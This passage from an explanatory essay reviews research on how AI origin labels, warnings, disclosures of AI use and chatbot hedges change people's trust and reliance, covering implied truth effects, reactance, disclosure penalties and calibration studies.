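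Tags may also protect readers less than the share of tagged stories suggests, because checking takes time and people see stories before they are tagged. According to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook needed more than three days in 2017 to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. Fact-checkers also concentrate on blatant falsehoods, so a slanted account of real events may go untagged and seem more credible because cruder stories have tags.

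### Missing labels on AI images

AI labels raise the same problem, but the inference needs an extra step. A missing "False" tag might mean that a story is true, but a missing AI label means at most that no AI made the picture, so the reader still has to decide whether the picture shows the event accurately.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Everyone saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs and six had images that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, another saw "Misleading" instead, and a third saw no labels. For each image, participants said whether the event had taken place.

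Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels on some images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth the size of that drop.

Confidence that an image was real rose by 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. Being more confident that a real photograph is real is not a mistake. The result could also mean that labels help unlabelled fakes pass as real, but on these figures they may help genuine pictures more.

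That reassurance is weak, however. The difference between 0.024 and 0.011 wasn't statistically significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their study was too small to settle the matter. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and skilled with the internet.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a much larger preprint, supports the basic effect. In its two survey experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants, partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. As in other studies, labels also lowered belief in posts with AI images even when the claims were true.

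Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments are the main evidence against an implied truth effect. In the first, labels had no statistically significant effect on ratings of unlabelled headlines, even when half of the AI-written ones had no label. "False" tags on all the false headlines didn't raise ratings of the true ones either. In the second, Altay and Gilardi told participants that every AI-generated headline would have a label, which should have made a missing label as informative as possible. Ratings of unlabelled headlines still rose by only 0.04 on a six-point scale, a rise that could easily have been due to chance.

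The headline study didn't find the effect, but it couldn't rule out one as small as other researchers have found, so the results conflict less than they seem to. On a scale from 0 to 1, its rise of 0.04 would be about 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.022. That interval includes the German estimate of 0.019 and the 0.011 that Pennycook and colleagues found in their first experiment.

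There is also good reason to expect a weaker effect for headlines. Altay and Gilardi think that people assume headlines are human-written unless they are labeled as AI-generated, so a missing label would add little. Learning that a person wrote a headline also gives readers little reason to believe it, whereas learning that a camera took a picture gives them more reason to believe that the scene existed.

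### When a real photograph supports a false claim

A missing AI label is a poor reason to believe a photograph's caption. A flood photograph captioned with the wrong country is the kind of post that AI labels made more believable in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

The researchers recruited half of their participants in the US and half in the EU. They considered three ways labels might work. Labels might remind people to think about whether every post is true, or only the labelled posts. Or people might use labels as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true.

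The results fit the shortcut best, since judgements of three of the four kinds of post moved in the direction it predicts. Only judgements of true claims with human-made images did not change. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none (d = .05, or a twentieth of a standard deviation), and the difference was only just statistically significant.

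Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest an alternative to implied truth, which is that labels might make people watch for AI and so pay less attention to older tricks, such as a misleading caption. If so, readers don't infer anything from the missing label, and telling them that many AI images go unlabelled wouldn't help, but reminding them that real photographs can have false captions might.

One group in the survey saw some labels in the wrong places, and some AI images had no label. This group was worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than the group that saw correct labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI images when other images are labelled. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because losing a label's direct warning would make people do worse even if they inferred nothing from its absence. Isolating the inference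 requires a comparison with the same unlabelled images in a group that saw no labels, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did.

### How much AI content gets a label

Coverage of AI labels is patchy, although it is much better than Instagram's coverage of false claims. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. For a second audit, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reported these results:

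| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a picture was labelled depended partly on which tool had made it. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, while Instagram recognised some Meta images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

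The German experiment suggests roughly how much coverage labels need to lower the average perceived authenticity of AI images. With a direct effect of 0.09 and a spillover of 0.019, coverage must exceed 17%. With the spillover of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images in particular, it must exceed 11%. Four of the five platforms are well above both thresholds, and Instagram falls between them. The spillover would probably be smaller at low coverage, which would make the labels more effective than these estimates suggest.

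However, the audits may overstate how well platforms label AI content, because Indicator used well-known tools, most of which attach a machine-readable mark to what they make. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark, or take a screenshot to remove a mark stored in the file's metadata. The AI images most likely to mislead are therefore the least likely to have a label, and they gain the most credibility if users trust unlabelled pictures.

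When a platform mistakenly leaves an obviously artificial picture unlabeled, users learn that coverage is incomplete, which could partly correct their trust in the labeling system. A few people in the focus groups said such cases would quickly make them lose trust in it. Some loss of trust is appropriate if the system misses half of the AI images, even though a platform would regard it as a failure.

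### Warnings that lower belief in everything

Some warnings have the opposite spillover effect. In the tainted truth effect, a general or misplaced warning makes people believe true content less.

Misplaced warnings are a simpler case than missing labels. A summary of work by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, reports that people roughly followed an AI model's fact-checks even when these were wrong, so the fact-checks could reduce belief in true headlines that the model had called false.

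General warnings can cause similar harm even though they don't mislabel any particular item. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Hoes and colleagues in which three strategies against misinformation lowered belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to think any video was fake, including real ones.

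The Bayesian argument can account for both kinds of spillover. It kept the share of false posts fixed at half, but a reader may not know that share and may learn about it from the warnings. Suppose she used to think that 20% of posts were false, so she gave a typical post an 80% chance of being true. After seeing a lot of tags, she decides that half of all posts are false and that checkers catch 30% of the false ones. The missing tag then raises her belief in an untagged post from 50% to 59%, but this is still below her original 80%, so the tags have made her more suspicious overall.

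If so, implied truth should be strongest when tags are specific, easy to notice and apparently thorough, and when they don't change how much falsehood readers think there is. General suspicion should dominate when a warning doesn't single out any item, as with a banner about deepfakes at the top of a feed, or when the number of labels surprises readers. No experiment seems to have varied all these conditions together.

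The two effects can also cancel out. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found that labelling some AI-generated political images had almost no total effect on whether people thought later unlabelled ones were human-made. The analysis suggests that the labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical, by about the same amount. The near-zero total is better supported than this explanation, because two opposing effects in the same person are hard to separate.

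So far, AI labels on individual items haven't caused much general suspicion. The label in the British study by Wang and colleagues didn't increase concern about misinformation, and trust in the news stayed about the same in both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments. But those participants saw at most 16 headlines, and a year of labels on every third picture might have a different effect.

How people read a label can also depend on what they believe about the surrounding content. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw human-written Airbnb profiles, some of them attributed to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. If nearly everything in a feed came from AI, a label might matter less and its absence might matter more.

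### Labels for real or verified content

"TRUE" tags removed the implied truth effect for news stories, so the obvious remedy for images is to label those that AI didn't make. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a "Human-made" label but haven't tested it. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos, if the file's metadata confirms it.

Such labels would have to cover a great deal of content to be fair. Most genuine photographs lack the necessary metadata, and uploading a picture to some sites can remove it. In the experiment with "TRUE" tags, willingness to share true but unchecked stories fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. A witness who photographs a riot on an old phone could lose credibility in the same way, while a news agency with newer cameras would gain it.

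Labeling both AI and human work may also widen the gap in how accurate readers think they are. Altay and Gilardi cite a study in which headlines attributed to AI scored 1.9 percentage points lower for accuracy than headlines attributed to people, when each participant saw only one kind of label. When participants saw both kinds, the gap was 3.63 points. An accurate AI-drafted article would probably be at a greater disadvantage in a feed that also labeled human work.

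The flood photograph with the false caption is a bigger problem. A "Captured with a camera" label would be accurate, but some readers would take it as support for the caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of a piece of media with that of the marks showing where it came from.

Web browsers had this problem with the padlock icon. The padlock meant only that the connection to a site was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read what passed between the site and the user. A fraudster could set up an encrypted site as easily as anyone else, but many users took the padlock as a sign that they could trust the site. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023 with an icon that looks like a settings control.

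Nearly all sites were encrypted by then, so Chrome could take the better approach of marking the few unencrypted ones "Not secure" and leaving the rest alone. Platforms can't do the same with AI images because they miss too many of them. The padlock shows that accurate wording behind an icon isn't enough if people take the icon to mean something broader. "Captured with a camera" is at least more specific than a padlock or a green tick. "Verified" would be worse than either, since readers would have to guess what had been verified.

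"TRUE" tags on news stories don't have this flaw, because they concern the claim itself. Their drawback is that fact-checkers who can't keep up with false stories would have to spend some of their time confirming true ones.

### Telling readers that coverage is partial

An easier remedy is to tell people that many items without a label are unchecked. Pennycook and colleagues did this in their second experiment and still found the spillover. But they also told people that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines, which gave readers good reason to trust the untagged ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a platform that tells users it checks only 3% of items.

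If the Bayesian argument is right, telling readers what share of posts is checked should matter more than a general caution. "Some posts have not been checked" is compatible with 3% coverage or 97%, so readers can keep whatever estimate they had. A platform that wrote "We label about one in seven AI images" would give them almost no reason to trust an unlabelled picture. Such a low figure would also embarrass the platform, which may be why platforms don't publicize these figures.

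A stated figure would need regular updating, because coverage differs between tools and changes within months. It should also describe the cases that matter. LinkedIn could accurately say that it labels two-thirds of AI images from the best-known tools, and a reader might wrongly apply that figure to a fake from a tool that leaves no mark. Even a good statement would be a passive notice that people could easily overlook. A platform would do better to put it where people go to ask about a particular picture, such as in a menu item that explains why the picture has no label.

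## Reactance, and the other ways disclosure lowers trust

A reader can also notice a warning, understand it and do the opposite. Suppose the chatbot had told the cat owner, "You must never rely on AI for your pet's health. Call a vet immediately." She was already thinking of calling, but she dislikes taking orders from software, so she closes the chat and doesn't call.

Her response would be an example of reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four steps. First, a person feels free to choose. Second, something threatens that freedom, such as pressure from a persuasive message. Third, the threat produces reactance, the motive to get the freedom back. Fourth, the person restores the freedom directly, by doing what the message forbids, or indirectly, for instance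 by rejecting the message or disparaging its source.

Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and counter-arguing. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, participants reported whether a message "tried to make a decision for me", whether it irritated them and whether their thoughts about it were mostly negative. These answers are ambiguous, since people also think badly of a message that is wrong. Someone who agrees that a message "tried to manipulate me" may be concerned about deception, which *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats as a different motive from a threat to freedom. Anger is stronger evidence of reactance when people also move against the message, such as by wanting a product more because of its warning.

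Most bad responses to a notice have causes other than reactance. A reader who trusts an article less after seeing an AI label may simply prefer human writing, which is AI aversion. Or she may know that AI often gets such articles wrong, in which case learning that this AI is accurate should restore her trust. A reader who dismisses a "False" tag may distrust the fact-checkers, and the same tag from someone she trusts might well persuade her. Reactance requires her to feel pressured, so it should get worse when a notice adds an instruction.

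### Forbidden fruit

Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments on warning labels for violent television programmes, published by Bushman and Stack in 1996. In the first, warnings made people more interested in the programmes, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesperson on public health. In the second, the warnings especially attracted people who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". In the third, warnings that added "viewer discretion is advised" raised interest more than labels that only said a film contained some violence.

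The third experiment matters most here. Some viewers want violence, and a warning helps them find it. But the plain label did too, so the extra interest seems to come from the warning's advice. Age may also make a difference. Gosselt and colleagues (2012) cite an overview in which high age ratings and content warnings attracted children aged 8 to 17 but could put off younger ones.

Bushman (1998) tried the same comparison on cream cheese in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*. Each of 360 students saw full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free versions. One group saw no labels, another saw the percentage of calories from fat, and a third saw that percentage followed by a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese and then chose one to eat.

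Compared with no label, the plain label reduced students' desire to taste the full-fat cheese, while the warning neither reduced nor increased it. Students who saw the warning wanted the cheese somewhat more than those who saw the plain label, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Bushman concludes that the warning made people want the fatty product more, but the results fit a milder claim, that adding a warning to a fact may undo some of the fact's effect on desire.

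The students who saw the warning still craved the fatty cheese, but when they chose a cheese to eat, the warning shifted them towards lower-fat versions about as much as the number alone did. Bushman didn't ask the students whether the labels threatened their freedom, because the question would have given away the purpose of the study. Reactance is therefore a fairly uncertain inference from the pattern of results.

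### Graphic cigarette warnings

Cigarette warnings are a harder test, because smokers see them many times a day and have a strong reason to resent them. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, put new labels on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Half the smokers got text and pictures showing the harms of smoking on the top half of the front and back. The others got one of the existing text warnings on the side.

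*Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk* (Hall, Sheeran and colleagues, 2017) used the same trial to test whether reactance weakened the pictures' effect. The researchers asked smokers whether the warning annoyed them, tried to manipulate them, or showed an "overblown" health effect. The pictures provoked more reactance, and smokers with more reactance had weaker intentions to quit. But the pictures also provoked fear, disgust and regret, which were associated with stronger intentions. The researchers estimated that these emotions raised intentions by about 0.18 on a standardised scale and that reactance lowered them by about 0.05, a little over a quarter of the gain from emotion.

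Over the four weeks, 40% of smokers with picture labels reported trying to quit, compared with 34% of those with text only. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group reported having gone at least a week without smoking. Some of the difference may come from the pictures' size and position, which made them much harder to miss. Even so, the labels that provoked more reactance also got more people to try to quit.

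Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, followed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the US and found that those whom the warnings made angrier were slightly more likely to try to quit in the next four months. Each extra point of anger on a seven-point scale went with about 4% higher odds of trying. Angrier smokers were also more likely to avoid the warnings, for example by covering them up, but 59% of the people who avoided warnings tried to quit, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Cho and colleagues think the anger is a sign of concern about smoking. The study was observational, so the anger may not have caused any of the attempts.

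The two studies disagree about the direction of the relationship, perhaps because they measured different things. Cho and colleagues asked only about anger, annoyance and irritation, while Hall and colleagues also asked whether the warning exaggerated. A smoker who is furious about a warning but believes it still has good reason to act on it, whereas one who thinks it is exaggerated has much less. If this explanation is right, complaints that an AI notice is annoying are weak evidence that it has failed, and complaints that it is exaggerated are more worrying.

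### Fact-checkers whom readers distrust

If warnings commonly backfired, the effect should be easiest to find among people who dislike the source. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false news posts, either with no warnings or with warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. Reynolds (2024), in *Fact checks work*, reports these reductions, relative to the group without warnings:

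| Trust in fact-checkers | Fall in belief in false headlines | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | nearly 30% | nearly 25% |
| Lowest quarter | about 20% | – |
| No trust | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Warning labels lowered belief even among people who said they had no trust in fact-checkers, but the effect was less than half the average, so distrust of the labeller clearly matters. Reynolds gives two explanations from the paper for why these people responded at all. They may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about their reputation if they share something marked as false, though this explains sharing better than belief.

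An average could hide a minority who believed the headlines more out of defiance. The experiments also weren't a strong test of reactance theory, because a "False" tag tells people what someone has found, without telling them what to do. Still, they are strong evidence against the popular worry that labelling falsehoods makes distrustful people believe them. The Chinese experiment in which AI labels made false health posts more credible doesn't support that worry, because the label gave readers no advice to defy.

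Who issues the warning may still matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites a study in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI. A company that uses one AI model to warn people about another might therefore get less compliance than these figures suggest.

### The penalty for admitting to AI use

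An origin label describes content, but people also disclose their own AI use, as when a colleague mentions that ChatGPT drafted her report. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments that such disclosures reduce trust in the person who makes them. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In one experiment, which Glessmer (2025) describes, students trusted a teacher who admitted to grading a test with AI less than one who mentioned a teaching assistant or said nothing.

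Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality, commitment and authenticity. If a manager discloses that she shortlisted job candidates with ChatGPT, her team may think that people don't normally hire this way, that she is avoiding the work, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. In a further experiment, disclosure lowered all three ratings, and a statistical model in which each affected the next accounted for the fall in trust. The order of these effects is less certain than the fall in trust, because an experiment that varies only disclosure can't easily show which impression came first.

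The team's loss of trust in the manager fits AI aversion in the broad sense of rating someone lower because AI was involved. It isn't reactance, because nobody has told the team to do anything and they have no lost freedom to regain. It can't be a simple dislike of machines either, because people trusted the disclosing human even less than an AI doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion about the human's role. For example, if a teacher marks a test with AI, students can't tell how much of the judgement was the teacher's, a confusion that doesn't arise when an AI marks it alone.

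Some of the penalty may also be reasonable. A teacher who hands the marking to AI has probably spent less time on it, so a student may be right to think less of the teacher's commitment. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, as we would expect if people were updating on evidence. But the penalty didn't disappear in this group, so beliefs about accuracy probably don't explain all of it.

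More detail doesn't reliably help. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which detailed disclosures about a news outlet's AI use and human oversight reduced reported trust and subscriptions, although readers had said they preferred detail. The same disclosures led more people to check sources. Readers who check more and trust a little less may be better informed, even if an editor might count the result as a failure.

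### Profiles and sales calls

An older result shows how much the penalty depends on the setting. In the Airbnb experiment described earlier, attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect in 2019. It resembles the typicality part of Schilke and Reimann's account. If every host uses AI, readers learn little about a host from it, but if only some do, using it stands out and may suggest that a host put little effort into her profile. Here too, the explanation doesn't involve a threat to anyone's freedom.

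Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for a similar suspicion in 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Amazon is a mixed environment like the one Jakesch and colleagues studied, and readers mostly have no label. Suspicion of AI authorship appeared in 35.1% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI and in no more than 6% in any other category, though every category had some, including gardening. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, and their dislike of the book may have led them to suspect AI rather than the reverse.

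In a field experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold about as well as proficient human staff. When the same chatbots disclosed at the start of the call that they were chatbots, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers hung up sooner and saw the disclosed chatbots as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

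That looks like aversion, because the disclosure added no new demand. The sales call put pressure on people whether or not the chatbot identified itself. Customers may also have felt free to hang up on a machine when they would have been embarrassed to hang up on a person. If so, part of the lost revenue would have come from politeness that the company obtained by deception, and customers were arguably better off without it.

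The 80% figure is dated. Few of those customers would have had a long conversation with a capable chatbot, whereas over a billion people now use AI. Schilke and Reimann's work suggests that a disclosure penalty persisted into 2025, but it concerns people who use AI, so it doesn't show how much a company would lose today by identifying its chatbot. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act now gives companies little choice about whether to do so.

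### Does disclosure reward concealment?

If disclosing AI use lowers trust and saying nothing does not, honest people end up less trusted for giving information that everyone wants. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* warns that this can discourage transparency and penalise people who comply even when their work is just as good. A creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* described a backlash against another artist who had used AI only to adjust an animation's colours, and artists who see this happen learn not to disclose.

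One reply is that getting caught is worse. Schilke and Reimann did find that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did. But whether that makes honesty the better bet depends on the chance of exposure. Let D be the trust someone loses by disclosing, E the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and p the chance of exposure. Concealment costs pE on average, so it is the cheaper option whenever

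p < D / E

If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure does, concealment preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. If exposure lowers trust four times as much, the threshold is 25%.

Readers probably have a low chance of recognizing ordinary text as AI-written. Dibia cites experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written self-presentations and were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. People who write with AI every day do much better on non-fiction, so an author whose readers are programmers runs a bigger risk of detection than one who writes romances. Dibia also cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which books with substantial detected AI text reached the top sales ranks, and none of them disclosed AI use.

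Even suspicion of AI authorship doesn't always hurt a book much. The book that reviewers in Dibia's sample flagged most often still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample contained only bestsellers and so excluded any book that suspicion had kept from selling well.

A more hopeful reply is that norms will change. If the penalty comes partly from AI use being unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, and the replicant effect also suggests this. The newsletter of the journal that published the 2025 paper notes that norms about AI are still developing, and the University of Arizona says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. But familiarity would mainly make AI use seem more typical. A student could find it normal for teachers to grade with AI and still think her own teacher had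 taken the easy way out.

The third reply is that everyone should have to disclose, so that AI users who admit it are no longer at a disadvantage to those who hide it. A universal duty can serve that purpose even if all AI users lose the same amount of trust relative to people who don't use AI. Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory is therefore not quite the refutation people sometimes take it to be.

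Enforcement matters because if most people comply with a disclosure duty and a few don't, the implied authenticity effect could make those few more credible than they were before the duty existed. Platforms' patchy labelling of AI images suggests that even a uniform duty can be applied very unevenly.

The argument about concealment is fairly strong for individual writers and artists, because readers rarely catch them, but much weaker for a company that runs a chatbot. Millions of people use the product, and journalists and regulators can test it, so someone will almost certainly find out.

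### Caveats, referrals and hedges

The cat owner's chatbot isn't trying to conceal anything, but it can phrase its caution in ways that put more or less pressure on her. Here are three replies it might give about the bite of peace lily:

- "You should never rely on AI for this. You must put your cat's welfare first."
- "I can't advise on this. Please consult a vet."
- "One bite probably doesn't need a vet, but I'm not sure, because I don't know how much she swallowed."

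The first reply is a lecture, and it has most of the features that, in theory, provoke reactance. *Psychological Reactance Overview-Steindl*, a set of notes on a 2015 review of the field, lists "should", "ought", "must" and "need" as words that people find more threatening. The reply also implies that she might not have put her cat first. A starker version, "Call a vet now or gamble with her life," would probably be worse. In experiments by Bünzli and colleagues, people felt that environmental messages threatened their freedom more when they set a good choice beside a bad one than when they showed only the good one.

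As worded, the second reply takes away the answer she came for. If the chatbot answered first and then suggested a vet, she would lose nothing and could ignore the suggestion. The stakes matter too. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that people's reactions to a restriction depend on its severity, its context and what it means for their future. If her cat had chewed a true lily, she would probably see the referral as justified. She might also reject a referral because she can't afford the fee, and a researcher could easily mistake that for defiance.

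The third reply doesn't tell her what to do. It resembles the plain fat label, while the lecture resembles the Surgeon General's warning. She may trust the chatbot less after reading the hedge, but she would be updating on the information in it, which is the purpose of a hedge.

These predictions come from theory, and no study appears to have measured reactance to an assistant's caveats, unwanted referrals or hedges. The closest is *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which compared styles of chatbot feedback on people's behaviour. It connects the direct style's assertive language with threats to autonomy. The polite style was inoffensive, but some participants felt nothing about its messages. A third, cheekier style seemed disobedient to participants, and they valued being "called out" by it. Bluntness may therefore be tolerable, or even welcome, when it doesn't sound like an order. People may also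 give a chatbot more leeway than a doctor, since, according to the notes on the 2015 review, a person is more threatening than a robot.

Researchers could easily test this directly by giving people the same answer with each of the three kinds of caution, asking the standard questions about freedom and anger, and recording whether they then checked the answer or contacted a professional. They need to record behaviour because people's reactions to a warning may not predict what they do. The students who saw the Surgeon General's warning wanted the fatty cheese but still avoided it, and the smokers with the more irritating labels made more attempts to quit. The cat owner might also be annoyed by "Call a vet immediately" and still call. A chatbot should accept that annoyance if the plant is a true lily, but if the cat took one bite of a peace lily, the same instruction would cost her a vet's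 fee and give her a reason to discount the next one.

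## Uncertainty statements: how wording and display change reliance

Unlike an origin label, which is either present or absent, a hedge can express different degrees of uncertainty. A chatbot can tell a cat owner that one bite of peace lily "almost certainly", "probably" or "possibly" doesn't need a vet, and each wording should leave her with a different amount of doubt. A hedge also applies to only one claim and comes from the chatbot itself, which may have information about its own reliability that no outside labeller has.

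Reactance is probably a minor problem because a hedge isn't a command. The bigger risks are that readers interpret "probably" differently than the designers intended, or that they understand it but rely on the claim as much as they would without it.

### Words and numbers from human experts

People disagree a lot about what probability words mean. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues studied how the public reads reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which officially defines such words. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Readers' estimates varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the definitions were. Printing the numbers next to the words brought their estimates closer to the definitions.

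A word like "probably" can't convey a precise probability if one user reads it as 60% and another as 90%. Numbers would avoid this problem, but experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit to a margin of error. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. People's prior beliefs about a topic such as immigration affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

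*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. It also cites research in which mild words such as "estimated" and "around" had no effect on trust. Uncertainty wording may therefore reduce trust more when it draws more attention to the doubt. "Around 4%" is an ordinary way to give a figure, but a separate sentence about its uncertainty can make readers wonder what went wrong.

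Averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people in a group of older studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of the opposite.

These studies treat lost trust as a harm, which makes sense for official statistics that are mostly sound. For a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, a hedge that doesn't reduce trust at all may have failed. Experiments on chatbots therefore need to measure appropriate reliance.

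### Medical answers with and without hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

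One of the AI groups saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
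|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

(The "agreement" of the group without AI is how often its members reached the same answer by themselves.)

First-person hedges reduced agreement and confidence, and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. All three changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges moved each measure in the same direction, but the changes were smaller and could have been due to chance.

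Random hedges made people more accurate, probably because the AI was right only half the time and people did better when something prompted them to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people drew on their own internet searches for 34% of their responses to hedged answers, compared with 23% for unhedged answers.

With a more accurate AI, random hedges could do harm. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% (8.4 points) when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% (3.0 points) when the AI was right. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, the average gain from hedging a randomly chosen answer is 8.4(1 − *a*) − 3.0*a* points, which is positive only if *a* is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but a chatbot that gets 95%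 of such questions right would probably make its users less accurate by hedging at random.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The group averages are consistent with this, although the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy. Within the impersonal group, however, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. Within the first-person group, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

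First-person hedges on some answers seem to have made people more sceptical of the rest, which is the opposite of an implied truth effect. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the gap is approximate.

People's explanations for the hedges fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, so it may cast doubt on everything else the speaker says, whereas "It's not clear" describes the question. A designer who wants users to doubt one claim without doubting the whole system might therefore prefer the impersonal form, even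 though it did less for accuracy in this experiment.

Neither form came close to solving the problem. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for people who saw the wrong answer with a first-person hedge.

### What users can tell from an ordinary answer

Without a hedge, users have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well users do this in experiments with 301 Americans, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question and a language model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

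They used two measures. Expected calibration error shows how far confidence is from accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that group's gap is 30 points. In every experiment with ordinary explanations, the error was much larger for people's confidence than for the model's. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

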